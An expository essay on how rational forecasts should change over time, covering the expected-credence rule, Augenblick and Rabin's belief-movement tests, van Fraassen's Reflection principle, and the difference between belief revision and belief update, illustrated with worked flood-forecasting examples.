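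Mutable futurists also have to accept the even stranger result that a neighbour who said on Monday that Saturday would be dry may have said something false, and that the forecaster, had she said that the town would flood, may have said something true. Kvanvig raised this problem about another of Geach's examples, a boy named Johnny who is going to bleed to death until an operation saves him. Kvanvig thought that people who had said Johnny would die should admit afterwards that they were wrong. *Geachianism* denies this, arguing that if Johnny really was going to die, they were right at the time and should be thankful that the future changed. Todd adds that this fits a story in the Book of Isaiah, in which God tells King Hezekiah that he is going to die, then gives him another fifteen years when he prays.

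One can read that story as a warning with an unspoken condition, and people seem to treat ordinary predictions about a date as claims about what happens on that date. Someone who bet on Monday that the town would flood on Saturday would have lost. She would have to pay even if she protested that the town really was going to flood when she made the bet.

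## How a forecast for one date should move

On Monday, a forecaster estimated the chance that a town would flood on Saturday. She raised her estimate on Tuesday and lowered it sharply on Wednesday. All three estimates may have been reasonable, because she had different evidence each day. A bet on Monday that the town would flood may also have been reasonable, even though it lost. But not every sequence of forecasts is reasonable, because probability theory limits which way a person can expect her own forecast to move and how far it should move on average.

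### A fixed date and a moving one

Both limits apply only to forecasts about a single date. A five-day-ahead forecast made on Monday is about Saturday, and one made on Tuesday is about Sunday. If a forecaster has thought all along that the river will be highest on Sunday, her five-day-ahead forecast will rise from Monday to Tuesday without her changing her mind, and she could have predicted that rise.

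Economists call repeated forecasts about a single date "fixed-event" forecasts, and those whose target date moves forward each time "rolling-event" forecasts. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts* uses the first kind to study expectations about UK inflation. Respondents forecast each of seven annual inflation rates every month for about two years. Because they forecast the same rate repeatedly, the study could test whether they made the best use of their information in ways that rolling-event forecasts don't allow.

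### The flood in numbers

Suppose that a flood on Saturday depends on how much snow is melting in the hills and on whether the gates are open. On Monday the forecaster has a credence of 0.5 that the snowpack is heavy and 0.5 that it is light. She has a credence of 0.4 that the engineers will drop their plan and open the gates, and she thinks this doesn't depend on the snow. From past years she takes the probability of a flood to be:

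| | Heavy snowpack | Light snowpack |
|---|---|---|
| Gates shut | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gates open | 0.1 | 0 |

If the gates stay shut, the probability of a flood is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.50. If they open, it is 0.05. Her forecast, all things considered, weights these by how likely she thinks each is:

(0.6 × 0.50) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.32

On Tuesday she reads the gauge. A high reading has probability 0.9 if the snowpack is heavy and 0.3 if it is light, so on Monday she expects one with probability 0.6. If she gets one, Bayes' rule tells her to raise her credence in a heavy snowpack to (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.6, which is 0.75. Her other credences follow from that:

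| | Monday | After a high reading | After a low reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snowpack | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Flood, supposing the gates stay shut | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.275 |
| Flood, supposing the gates open | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.0125 |
| Flood, all things considered | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

On Tuesday the reading is high, so her forecast rises from 0.32 to 0.42. On Wednesday the engineers open the gates, and her forecast falls to 0.075. The arithmetic is the same for both changes, although on Tuesday she learned about snow that was there all along and on Wednesday about something the engineers had just done.

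The forecaster's figures of 0.65 on Tuesday and 0.075 on Wednesday answer different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much her forecast changed. The first is the probability that the town will flood if the gates stay shut, and the second is the probability that it will flood given everything she knows at the time. Her answer to the second question fell from 0.42 on Tuesday to 0.075 on Wednesday. Her answer to the first is still 0.65 on Wednesday, though she would now say that the town *would have* flooded with that probability.

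The gap between 0.65 and 0.075 is her estimate of how much the engineers reduced the danger by opening the gates. It is larger than the fall in her forecast because on Tuesday she already thought they might open the gates.

This example is simpler than a real dam, where engineers are more likely to open the gates if there is a lot of snow. News that the gates had stayed shut would then be evidence that the snowpack was light, so the forecaster would have to separate what she should believe on hearing that news from what would happen if somebody kept the gates shut. In the example the two are the same, because she can't infer anything about the snow from the engineers' decision.

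### The expected-credence rule

On Monday the forecaster doesn't know what the gauge will show, but she can work out the average of her two possible Tuesday forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each reading is:

(0.6 × 0.42) + (0.4 × 0.17) = 0.32

This is exactly her forecast on Monday, and it is no coincidence. Let A be the claim that the town floods, E the claim that the gauge reads high, and C her credences on Monday. Either the gauge will read high or it won't, so

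C(A) = C(A and E) + C(A and not-E)

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

C(A) = C(E) × C(A | E) + C(not-E) × C(A | not-E)

Suppose a forecaster will learn tomorrow whether E is true and will conditionalize, which means that if she learns E, her new credence in A will be her old credence in A given E, and likewise for not-E. Her credence in A today is the average of those two possible credences, weighted by her probabilities for E and not-E, so it equals the expected value of her credence tomorrow. The same proof works for any number of possible observations. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

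The proof assumes that her credences obey the laws of probability and that she is sure she will learn exactly one of the things on her list, lose no information, and conditionalize on what she learns. It does not assume that her credences are accurate, since the average uses her own probabilities for the two readings. It does assume that she will be alive to learn which reading occurred. A patient may know that if she is alive next year, she will be more confident that her tumour was harmless, but that gives her no reason to be more confident now, because she may not survive.

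The rule allows the forecaster to expect a change. On Monday she is certain that her forecast will move on Tuesday, and thinks it will probably go up. But the possible fall of 0.15 is larger than the more likely rise of 0.10, so the expected change is zero. If she expected the gauge to raise her forecast on average, she would have to raise it on Monday.

*Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You*, an essay explaining an idea of Yudkowsky's, turns this into advice. Someone who can already tell that a set of exercises would convince her of something can believe it now and skip the exercises. The essay compares her to a stock market in which traders who can foresee tomorrow's opinion buy or sell today, so today's price already includes it. The advice is useful for people who put off an unwelcome conclusion until they have "looked into it properly", even though they know what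 they will find.

### How far a forecast should move

The rule also constrains the size of changes. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin show that if a person conditionalizes, the amount her beliefs move must, on average, equal the amount her uncertainty falls. They measure a move from p₁ to p₂ as (p₂ − p₁)² and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and zero when she is certain either way.

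The 2019 working version, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proves the result in a few lines. For a single change, some algebra gives

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p₁ − 1)(p₁ − p₂)

The person already knows p₁, and by the expected-credence rule the expected value of p₁ − p₂ is zero. So the expected value of the whole right-hand side is zero, and expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

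The forecast that supposes the gates stay shut provides a check:

| Reading | Probability | Forecast | Squared movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.6 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Low | 0.4 | 0.50 to 0.275 | 0.050625 | 0.050625 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.03375 | 0.03375 |

In this case the two sides match after each reading as well as on average. They do so whenever a forecast starts at 0.5, because 2p₁ − 1 is then zero. So the forecaster would pass this check even if she had badly misunderstood the gauge.

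Her all-things-considered forecast is a better illustration because it starts at 0.32. A high reading moves it closer to 0.5, so her uncertainty rises by 0.026. A low reading reduces her uncertainty by 0.0765. Weighted by the probability of each reading, her uncertainty falls by an average of 0.015, which is also the expected squared movement of her forecast. So evidence can leave a reasonable person more uncertain, but she can't expect it to do so on average.

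By Sunday she will know whether the town flooded, and her uncertainty will be zero. So on Monday the expected total of her squared movements equals her initial uncertainty, 0.32 × 0.68, or about 0.22. Her forecast went from 0.32 to 0.42, then to 0.075, and then to zero when Saturday turned out dry. The squares of these movements add up to about 0.13. If the town had flooded with the gates open, the total would have been about 0.98.

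Squaring the changes is important because a reasonable forecast can move up and down in tiny steps and cover any total distance, but the squares of those steps add up to little.

### What real forecasts do

Augenblick and Rabin tried the test on three sets of data. The first came from a project in which volunteers forecast world events between 2011 and 2014 and could change their forecasts at any time. It contains 593,218 forecasts from 3,408 people about 291 events. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, given how much uncertainty was resolved.

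The second was a baseball website, Fangraphs, which gives each team's probability of winning after every play. In one game in 2008, a home run raised the San Diego Padres' probability from 26.8% to 59.6%. Over 11,753 games, the site's forecasts moved about 7% too little. The site's algorithm apparently looks up how often teams won from similar positions in the past, so it may be inaccurate when baseball changes or when it treats dissimilar positions as similar.

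The third was the betting exchange Betfair, where Augenblick and Rabin treated the odds during a match as the market's credence. Using more than seven million observations from sporting events, they found about 5% too much movement. The excess fell to about 1% when they left out very small trades. The market came closest to the rule, even though it is made up of people, and people in the first data set revised their forecasts too much. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two groups were different people forecasting different things.

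Errors can also cancel out in figures like these. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If the two errors offset each other, someone's forecast would move by the right amount overall, even though nearly every individual change was the wrong size.

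### Judging one forecaster

The rule is about averages, so we can learn little from it about a single run of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin imagine Abigail, who gives the Republicans a 35% probability of winning an election, then 54%, then 78%, then 44%. If the next thing she learns is the result, her total movement will be 0.52 if the Republicans win and 0.40 if they lose. The expected total was 0.23, but many reasonable runs of forecasts move twice as much as expected.

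A more extreme total of squared changes is stronger evidence that a forecaster does not conditionalize. For a forecast that starts at 0.5 and ends in certainty, the expected total is 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a person who conditionalizes has less than a 5% chance of a total above about 2.07, and their calculations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. The 5% figure assumes that nobody chose the forecaster because of her record. Among a thousand reasonable forecasters, some will have large totals by chance, so the most erratic forecaster's total is not evidence against the rest.

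There is no similar cutoff for moving too little. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe during the many days before the election, and the probability that he makes none is 0.5. A reasonable forecaster raises her forecast very slightly after each day without a gaffe, and would drop it to zero after a gaffe. If he makes none, her forecast climbs from 0.5 to 1 in steps so small that their squares add up to almost zero. Her forecasts were reasonable, even though the steady climb looks the same as reacting too slowly. Each day she was nearly sure that her forecast would rise slightly the next day, but the small probability of a large fall offset the likely rise.

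The test is more informative when the same person makes many forecasts. Excess movement seems to be partly a stable habit, because people in the world-events project whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 for everybody and 0.71 for those who made an above-average number of forecasts.

It is harder to tell why a person's forecasts move too much. She may overreact to news, or she may forget what she knew before and give the latest news too much weight. Overreacting makes her too certain, while forgetting keeps her too uncertain, but an observer can't tell which is happening without knowing what the evidence supported. Careless reporting also adds movement. If her stated forecast differs from her real credence by random errors with variance σ², her expected excess movement rises by 2σ² at each step. Augenblick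 and Rabin thought it implausible that such errors were large enough to explain the 20% excess in the world-events data.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to AI agents built on language models, and checks whether changes in their credences depend on their earlier credences. An agent whose high credences tend to rise further is becoming entrenched, and one whose high credences tend to fall back has been overreacting. Random error also makes this check harder to interpret, because a stated credence that is too high by chance will usually be lower next time, which can look like overreaction.

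A forecaster who passes these tests may still be a poor one. If she never looks at the gauge, neither her forecast nor her uncertainty will change on Tuesday, so she passes. A forecaster can also fail the tests while being well calibrated, which means that things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. For example, the forecasts of someone who used only the latest reading could be well calibrated and still swing far too much.

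### Forecasts that creep

Economists usually forecast quantities such as inflation or the price of oil, not probabilities. The size of the changes in these forecasts is much weaker evidence of whether the forecaster is reasonable, because quantities have no fixed scale like the 0-to-1 scale for probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a reasonable person could be very likely to make any given sequence of such forecasts, however wild, if some possible outcomes were extreme enough.

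*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) tests whether earlier changes to a forecast predict later ones. Suppose a river forecaster predicts a level of 4.0 metres, and then a gauge reading gives her good reason to predict 4.5. Out of caution, she raises her forecast only to 4.2, then takes another week to reach 4.5. Anyone who knows her habits can predict the second change from the first, so she should have gone straight to 4.5.

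Nordhaus calls forecasts "weakly efficient" if their past changes don't help predict later changes or the final error. He tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests one change tended to precede another in the same direction.

Forecasters also sometimes do the opposite and take back part of each change. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, offers an interpretation of this pattern and shows how to combine forecasts of several events when there are too few forecasts of any one event. Forecasters who keep learning should become less uncertain as the date gets closer. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, found strong evidence that the uncertainty professional forecasters report does fall in this way.

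Forecasts can creep even when the forecaster's beliefs don't. She may have expected 4.5 metres from the start but published the change in instalments because she was afraid of looking erratic. Her published forecasts would then be predictable even though her credences were not.

### When a predictable drift is reasonable

These tests compare forecasts with what happened, whereas the expected-credence rule uses the forecaster's own expectations. The tests and the rule can give different results even when nobody has reasoned badly.

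For instance, suppose the forecaster has a credence of 0.5 that the gauge is broken and shows "high" or "low" at random. A high reading should raise her credence in a heavy snowpack from 0.5 to only about 0.64, and a low reading should lower it to about 0.33. She gives a high reading a probability of 0.55, so her expected credence after the reading is 0.5, as the rule requires. But if the gauge in fact works, high readings will come up 60% of the time, and over many similar springs her average credence after reading it will be about 0.515.

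*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives this drift as the product of her degree of distrust, the difference between how often the signal appears and how often it would appear if her suspicion were right, and how much the signal sways her. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.015. An economist with years of records could predict the drift, but the forecaster couldn't have predicted it on her first day. After enough springs, she should learn from the readings that the gauge works.

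*Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* concludes that they do not. It argues that rational people can make errors that look predictable afterwards, because the economy changes in ways that nobody could have foreseen or assigned a probability to. This fairly defends a forecaster whose errors change direction from one period to the next. It is less convincing for the pattern Nordhaus found, because a forecaster could notice from her own past record that a rise in her forecast is usually followed by another.

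### Trusting a later self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger principle, which he called Reflection. For any claim A and any number x,

C_today(A | my credence in A tomorrow will be x) = x

A person who obeys Reflection treats her later credence as she would treat an expert's. If she learned only that tomorrow she would consider a flood 42% likely, she would consider it 42% likely now. Averaging over all the credences she might have tomorrow gives the expected-credence rule.

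Van Fraassen first defended Reflection with an argument about betting. Suppose the forecaster's credence in a flood is 0.42 today, and she is certain that it will be 0.60 tomorrow. She should be willing to sell a ticket today for £42 that pays £100 if the town floods, and to buy it back tomorrow for £60. She would then lose £18 whether or not the town floods. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) explains that he also thought stating a credence is more like making a commitment than describing one's state of mind. On that view, saying "I think a flood is 42% likely, but tomorrow I'll wrongly think it is 60% likely" is odd in the same way as making a promise and adding that you won't keep it.

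But sometimes people should expect to be wrong tomorrow. A commenter on the essay about future credences chose a long password and confidently predicted that he would forget it within a week. It would be silly for him to doubt today that he knows it. Similarly, if the forecaster expects to forget Tuesday's reading by Friday and go back to 0.32, that gives her no reason to give up 0.42 today.

Another exception is when you expect to become irrational. The same commenter imagined a machine that will make him believe the moon is made of green cheese. Philosophers have long used the example of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would cloud his judgement. He had his sailors tie him to the mast instead of trusting in advance what the song would make him believe. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that most of his critics' examples resembled this story, and replies with a more general version of Reflection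 that doesn't rely on the argument about betting.

In cases like these, the betting argument seems to show only that a person who expects to become unreasonable can expect to lose money. If she changed her credence now to match the one she expects to have, she would avoid the sure loss, but she would be betting today on something she has no reason to believe. She would do better to refuse tomorrow's bets in advance, if she can.

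Reflection is false without restrictions, and the obvious repair is to limit it to later credences that a person expects to reach by learning and good reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that if the machine worked by showing people evidence about the moon, they should trust the result. But for somebody who will conditionalize and forget nothing, the limited principle already follows from the laws of probability, so it adds no further requirement. Spohn (2023) writes that Reflection is well known to hold only under restrictions, but that philosophers have no clear account of how to amend or complete it. He proposes adding an equally strong backward-looking principle.

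Even the limited principle can't justify a credence by itself. If someone has a credence of 0.93 in a claim only because she predicts that she will, and her prediction comes true only because she followed the principle, she could have picked any number. There has to be some evidence or reasoning that would lead her later self to 0.93, and she has to be able to say roughly what it is.

A forecaster who can predict which way her opinion will change should ask why. If she expects to be more worried by Friday because she has been putting off a calculation that will probably come out badly, she should be more worried now. If she expects it because the sound of rain at night always makes her panic, she should leave her forecast alone, and perhaps give Thursday's figure to a colleague who is less prone to panic.

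## Revising a belief and updating it for a changed world

The forecaster used the same arithmetic for Tuesday's news about the snow and Wednesday's news about the gates, but many logicians and computer scientists think the two kinds of news require different rules. They say people revise their beliefs when they learn more about a world that has stayed the same, and update them when the world has changed.

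### The book and the magazine

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief revision in 1985, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* still calls it the dominant one. They treat a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* (Friedman and Halpern, 1999) traces the theory to the philosophy of science, where people wanted to know when it is rational for a scientist to change her theories. The laws of physics don't change while she does her experiments, so if a result contradicts what she believed about them, her earlier belief was wrong.

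The theory has eight rules, and most of them spell out the idea that she should change her beliefs as little as possible. If a new claim is consistent with what she believes, she adds it, draws the consequences, and gives up nothing. If it contradicts her beliefs, she has to give some of them up, but the rules don't specify which.

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in 1991 that no single set of rules suits every case. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), the book version of their paper, gives the example of a database entry that raises Joe's salary by 5%. The entry records a change in his salary rather than correcting a mistake about what he used to earn.

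In their best-known example, somebody knows that either a book or a magazine is on the floor of a room, but not both. If she looks through the door and sees the book there, she can conclude that the magazine isn't. If she doesn't look, and instead orders a robot to put the book on the floor, *Compositional Belief Update* (2014) explains that she should then believe the book is on the floor and have no opinion about the magazine. It may have been there all along, in which case the robot has put the book down beside it.

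In both versions she comes to believe that the book is on the floor, which is consistent with what she believed before. Under the 1985 rules, she would add this to her old beliefs and conclude that the magazine isn't on the floor. This conclusion is right when she looks but not when she sends the robot.

### One set of possibilities, or each one separately

She starts with two possible situations, "only the book" and "only the magazine". Under both theories, she looks for the closest situations in which the book is on the floor. We can measure distance here by the number of objects that would have to be in a different place.

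To revise, she treats her possibilities as a single set and finds the situations with the book on the floor that are closest to that set. "Only the book" is already in the set, so its distance is zero and no other candidate is as close. She keeps that situation and drops the other.

To update, she takes each possibility separately:

- If only the book was on the floor, the closest situation with the book there is the same one.
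- If only the magazine was on the floor, the closest situation with the book there is one where both are, since only the book has to move.

She ends up with "only the book" and "both". Katsuno and Mendelzon state this as a rule. If φ and ψ are two possibilities, α is the new claim and ◇ stands for updating, then

(φ or ψ) ◇ α = (φ ◇ α) or (ψ ◇ α)

Another of their rules is that her beliefs stay the same if she already believed α. They proved that a way of changing beliefs obeys all their rules exactly when it can be produced in this way from some measure of distance between situations.

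"Close" also means different things in the two theories, although counting objects works for both here. Lang (2007) points out in *Belief Update Revisited* that in updating, a situation is close if the world could easily reach it from its current state. In revision, a situation is close if the person finds it plausible given her beliefs.

The theories also differ about someone whose beliefs contradict each other. Revision lets her recover by adopting a consistent claim and starting again from there, but updating does not, because no possible situation matches her beliefs and so there is none to update.

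### Conditionalizing and imaging

Each theory has a counterpart for credences. The counterpart of revision is conditionalizing. Lewis described a counterpart of updating in 1976 and called it imaging. To image on a claim, a person takes the credence she gives to each situation and moves all of it to the closest situation in which the claim is true. If C is her old credence, her new credence in a situation w is

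C_α(w) = the sum of C(v) over every situation v whose closest α-situation is w

Suppose she thinks the book and the magazine equally likely to be the one on the floor.

| On the floor | At first | Conditionalizing, after she sees the book | Imaging, after the robot puts the book there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the book | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the magazine | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

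When she conditionalizes, her credence that the magazine is on the floor falls from 0.5 to 0. When she images, it stays at 0.5.

Lewis thought that conditionalizing and imaging each change credences as little as possible, but in different senses. Conditionalizing keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the situations that remain, so if one was twice as likely as another, it still is. Imaging can change those ratios, but it never moves credence further than it has to. Lewis also showed that imaging gives the probability of a counterfactual, at least if there is always exactly one closest situation. So somebody who conditionalizes on Oswald's innocence concludes that another person shot Kennedy, while somebody who images on it concludes that Kennedy would have lived.

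The same difference matters at a dam where the engineers' decision depends on the snow. Suppose that before reading any gauge, the forecaster has even credences about whether the snowpack is heavy. She thinks the engineers will open the gates with probability 0.7 if it is heavy and 0.1 if it is light, which makes 0.4 overall. The probabilities of a flood are the same as before: 0.8 and 0.2 with the gates shut, and 0.1 and 0 with them open. Compare the engineers' own decision with an order from a minister who knows nothing about the snow:

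| | Credence in a heavy snowpack | Credence in a flood |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers keep the gates shut | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| The minister orders them shut | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The engineers open the gates | 0.875 | 0.0875 |
| The minister orders them open | 0.50 | 0.05 |

If the engineers keep the gates shut, they have probably seen little snow, so the forecaster can worry a little less. The minister's order, which writers on causation would call an intervention, gives her no such reason to worry less.

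The figures for the minister come from imaging. She moves her credence in "heavy snow, gates open" to "heavy snow, gates shut", or the reverse, and doesn't change her opinion of the snow. The figures for the engineers come from conditionalizing, even in the row where the gates move. Opening the gates changes the river, but it is also evidence about snow that was already there, and imaging would ignore that evidence. So the minister has to ask both whether the news is about a change and whether the change is evidence of how things were before.

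### Updating as making something true

Lang uses this kind of case to criticize the usual account of updating. Someone believes that exactly one of Alice and Bob is in the office, and that each tends to stay once there. Then he sees Bob walk out. Bob must have been the one inside, so Alice wasn't, and nobody is there now.

Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules don't give this answer. They require him to update each possibility separately, including the one in which only Alice was in the office. Bob is already out in that possibility, so updating doesn't change it. The observer ends up thinking that Alice may still be inside, although he saw something that ruled this out.

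An example that unfolds over several days has the same result. On Monday, Alice is head of the computer science lab and Bob is head of the mathematics lab. On Tuesday somebody hears that one of them has resigned, and on Wednesday he hears that Charles now runs the mathematics lab. He ought to conclude that Bob resigned and that Alice still has her job. If he updates his beliefs instead of revising them, he believes that Charles has replaced Bob but has no opinion about whether Alice still has her job.

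Lang concludes that the new claim in an update is the effect of an action, not an observation, and that updating by a claim means working out what the world will be like after somebody makes the claim true. He compares it to sending out a robot with instructions to look at the state of the world, change it so that the claim is true, and never report back. In the office example, the order would be to make sure that Bob is out. Somebody who gave that order without looking would indeed not know whether Alice was in.

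What a person expects the robot to do depends on which version of updating they use. *Compositional Belief Update* describes a case in which neither the book nor the magazine is on the floor, and the robot has to put at least one of them there. If the person assumes the robot will change as little as possible, they will expect it to put down exactly one. Under a more permissive rule from the computer scientist Marianne Winslett, it may put down both. The permissive rule seems better, since the order doesn't forbid both.

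In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi (1999) also argue that "at least one" should not turn into "exactly one". They compared ten ways of updating and found that most of them violate most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules, but they consider all but one of the violated rules undesirable. Their criticism does not extend to the rule about taking each possibility separately, which Lang counts among the uncontroversial ones.

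### Two days of rain

Most people both expect the world to change and get evidence about it, so they need to do both things in turn. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a simple example. A guard works underground and never sees the weather. Each morning he sees whether the director arrives with an umbrella. He makes these assumptions:

- If it rains one day, it rains the next with probability 0.7. If it is dry one day, it rains the next with probability 0.3.
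- The director carries an umbrella with probability 0.9 on a rainy day and 0.2 on a dry one.

The guard starts on Monday with a credence of 0.5 in rain. He sees an umbrella and conditionalizes:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

Overnight he learns nothing, but the weather may change. To predict Tuesday, he takes each possibility for Monday separately and works out where it leads:

(0.82 × 0.7) + (0.18 × 0.3) = 0.63

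This prediction step is a probabilistic kind of updating. On Tuesday he sees another umbrella and conditionalizes again, which brings his credence in rain that day to 0.88. Engineers call this alternation of predicting and observing "filtering".

Tuesday's umbrella is also evidence about Monday, because rainy days tend to follow rainy days. If it rained on Monday, the probability of an umbrella on Tuesday was (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2), or 0.69. If Monday was dry, it was 0.41. So the guard should raise his credence that it rained on Monday from 0.82 to 0.88. Engineers call this use of later evidence to revise a belief about an earlier day "smoothing".

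| | Credence in rain on Monday | Credence in rain on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Before Monday's observation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After an umbrella on Monday | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| If there is an umbrella on Tuesday too | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| If there is no umbrella on Tuesday | 0.70 | 0.17 |

If the director comes without an umbrella on Tuesday, the guard's credence that it rained on Monday falls from 0.82 to 0.70. Monday's weather was already over, so he would hardly say that Monday had changed. His opinion of Monday changed because he got new evidence, much as a forecaster's opinion of the coming Saturday changes when she reads a gauge. People seem to distinguish a belief about a day from the day itself more easily when the day is in the past.

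Lang describes a logical version of this backward reasoning. Suppose a robot has made sure that the book or the magazine is on the floor, changing no more than it had to, and we then find the book there. Either the book was on the floor already, or neither object was. The magazine can't have been there alone, because the robot would then have moved nothing.

*On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination* (2016) proposes a single probabilistic model for both kinds of change, treating some new information as a report about a static world and some as a signal that an event has occurred. The guard always allows for a change in the weather before he looks and then treats whatever he sees as evidence, so he doesn't have to sort his observations into these two kinds.

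### Putting dates on the claims

Friedman and Halpern think the contrast between a static and a changing world is somewhat misleading. They argue that revision depends on the claims being static, meaning that their truth doesn't change over time. Claims that include a date are static in this sense, so a person who includes a date in every claim can revise her beliefs about a changing world.

The book and the magazine show how this works. Let the robot act between noon and one o'clock, and suppose that it always does what it is told. She considers two histories:

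- At noon only the book is on the floor. At one, still only the book is.
- At noon only the magazine is on the floor. At one, both are.

The book is on the floor at one in both histories. If she conditionalizes on that, she rules out neither, and her credence that the magazine is on the floor at one stays at 0.5. Imaging gave the same answer. If she had looked at noon and seen the book, she would have ruled out the second history, and that credence would have gone to 0.

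Friedman and Halpern prove a more general result. They order whole histories by how plausible a person finds them, which need not involve numbers. When the person learns something, she discards the histories it rules out and keeps the order of the rest. They show that both the 1985 theory and Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory work this way, but with different assumptions about which histories are plausible at the start. Once they add dates to the claims, updating comes very close to a form of revision.

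So a forecaster who thinks in dated events needs only one rule, which is why her arithmetic was the same on Tuesday and Wednesday. She still has to know how the world changes, but that knowledge is now part of her opinions about which histories are likely. That can be a lot to know, because even a world with only two possible states has infinitely many possible histories. Forecasters usually simplify the problem by assuming, as the guard did, that what happens next depends only on the present state.

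Friedman and Halpern also criticise both older theories for assuming that a person learns nothing from an observation except that it is true. Suppose a woman rarely goes down to her basement, but her children often leave the light on there. Seeing the basement light on suggests that she is in the basement, although the light being on doesn't suggest this by itself.

### When a surprise could mean error or change

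A person who finds something unexpected may not know whether she was wrong before or the world has changed since. Friedman and Halpern mention a database that lists Table 7 in Office 1 until somebody enters that it is in Office 2. Updating the database means taking the new entry as evidence that somebody moved the table, while revising it means taking the entry as evidence that the old record was wrong.

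With credences, nobody has to choose a rule first. Suppose an office manager has a credence of 0.9 that the table was in Office 1 last night and 0.1 that it was in Office 2. She thinks there is a 2% chance that somebody moved it to the other office overnight. This morning she sees it in Office 2, so there are two explanations:

- She was wrong, and the table hasn't moved: 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098
- She was right, and somebody moved it: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018

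The probability that she was wrong is 0.098 / 0.116, or about 0.84, even though she was fairly sure last night. If she knew that removal men were coming and put the chance of a move at 50%, the figures would be 0.05 for a mistake and 0.45 for a move, and she should be 90% sure that the table had moved. The answer depends on both how confident she was and how often tables move.

Always blaming a recent change can lead to serious mistakes. In another of Friedman and Halpern's examples, a woman parks her car with a full tank and goes indoors. When she comes out, the car is where she left it, but she later notices that the tank is no longer full. She might suspect that her husband borrowed the car while she was inside. But on their reading of Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory, she must conclude that the fuel disappeared after she came out. Her beliefs when she came out were the same as when she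 parked, and updating uses only her current beliefs, ignoring the hours when she couldn't see the car. Friedman and Halpern admit that this result depends partly on how they represent the theory.

They do prove, in the theory's favour, that a person's correct beliefs will stay correct if she learns enough about each change to make what really happened one of the closest possibilities. It may be reasonable to assume that a well-kept database gets this much information, but it is a strong assumption about someone sitting indoors.

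Sometimes no change in the world could explain a new observation, so we have to correct the earlier belief. If somebody thinks that James Bond may be dead and then sees him alive, she can't suppose that he has come back to life. She has to drop the possibility that he was dead, but Katsuno and Mendelzon's rule that each possibility is updated separately doesn't allow this.

Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, argues that everyday changes of mind mix revision and updating. In his model, learning about a change can also correct what a person believed beforehand, and pure revision and pure updating are special cases. Hunter and Delgrande (2011), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, study agents who may have started with false beliefs. They find that an agent can't always handle a series of actions and observations by updating for each action and revising for each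 observation in turn. An observation today may show that the agent was wrong about how things stood before yesterday's action, and the agent then has to work out again what the action did.

Somebody changing a belief doesn't always need to find out whether the world changed or the old belief was wrong. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* discusses a reasoner who comes to believe that Tweety, a bird, has a broken wing. Tweety may have just broken it, or the reasoner may have been wrong to think it was sound. The paper deliberately draws no strict line between the two explanations. That is fine if the reasoner only wants to know whether Tweety can fly today, but not if the question is whether she flew yesterday.

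### Beliefs about what time it is

Some beliefs become false even though the believer made no mistake and nothing in the river changed. On Monday the forecaster correctly believes that Saturday is five days away, but on Tuesday she has to stop believing it. Philosophers call such beliefs self-locating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines them as beliefs about one's own position in the world, as opposed to beliefs about what the world is like in itself.

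Someone who is certain on Monday that it is Monday can't come to believe on Tuesday that it is Tuesday by conditionalizing, because conditionalizing never lowers a credence of 1. Putting dates on her claims doesn't fully solve the problem, because she still needs to know today's date.

Schwarz's (2012) *Changing minds in a changing world* proposes a two-step rule. A person first moves her position in each possibility she considers forward to the next moment at which she receives information, and then conditionalizes on that information. Suppose the forecaster takes a strong sleeping pill on Monday night and thinks she is equally likely to wake on Tuesday or Wednesday. When she wakes, she shifts half of her credence to "It is Tuesday" and half to "It is Wednesday". She then looks out of the window to see whether the gates are open. She knows that the engineers won't open them before Wednesday,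 and she has a credence of 0.4 that they will be open when she looks if it is Wednesday. If the gates are open, it must be Wednesday. If they are shut, her credence that it is Tuesday should be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.63.

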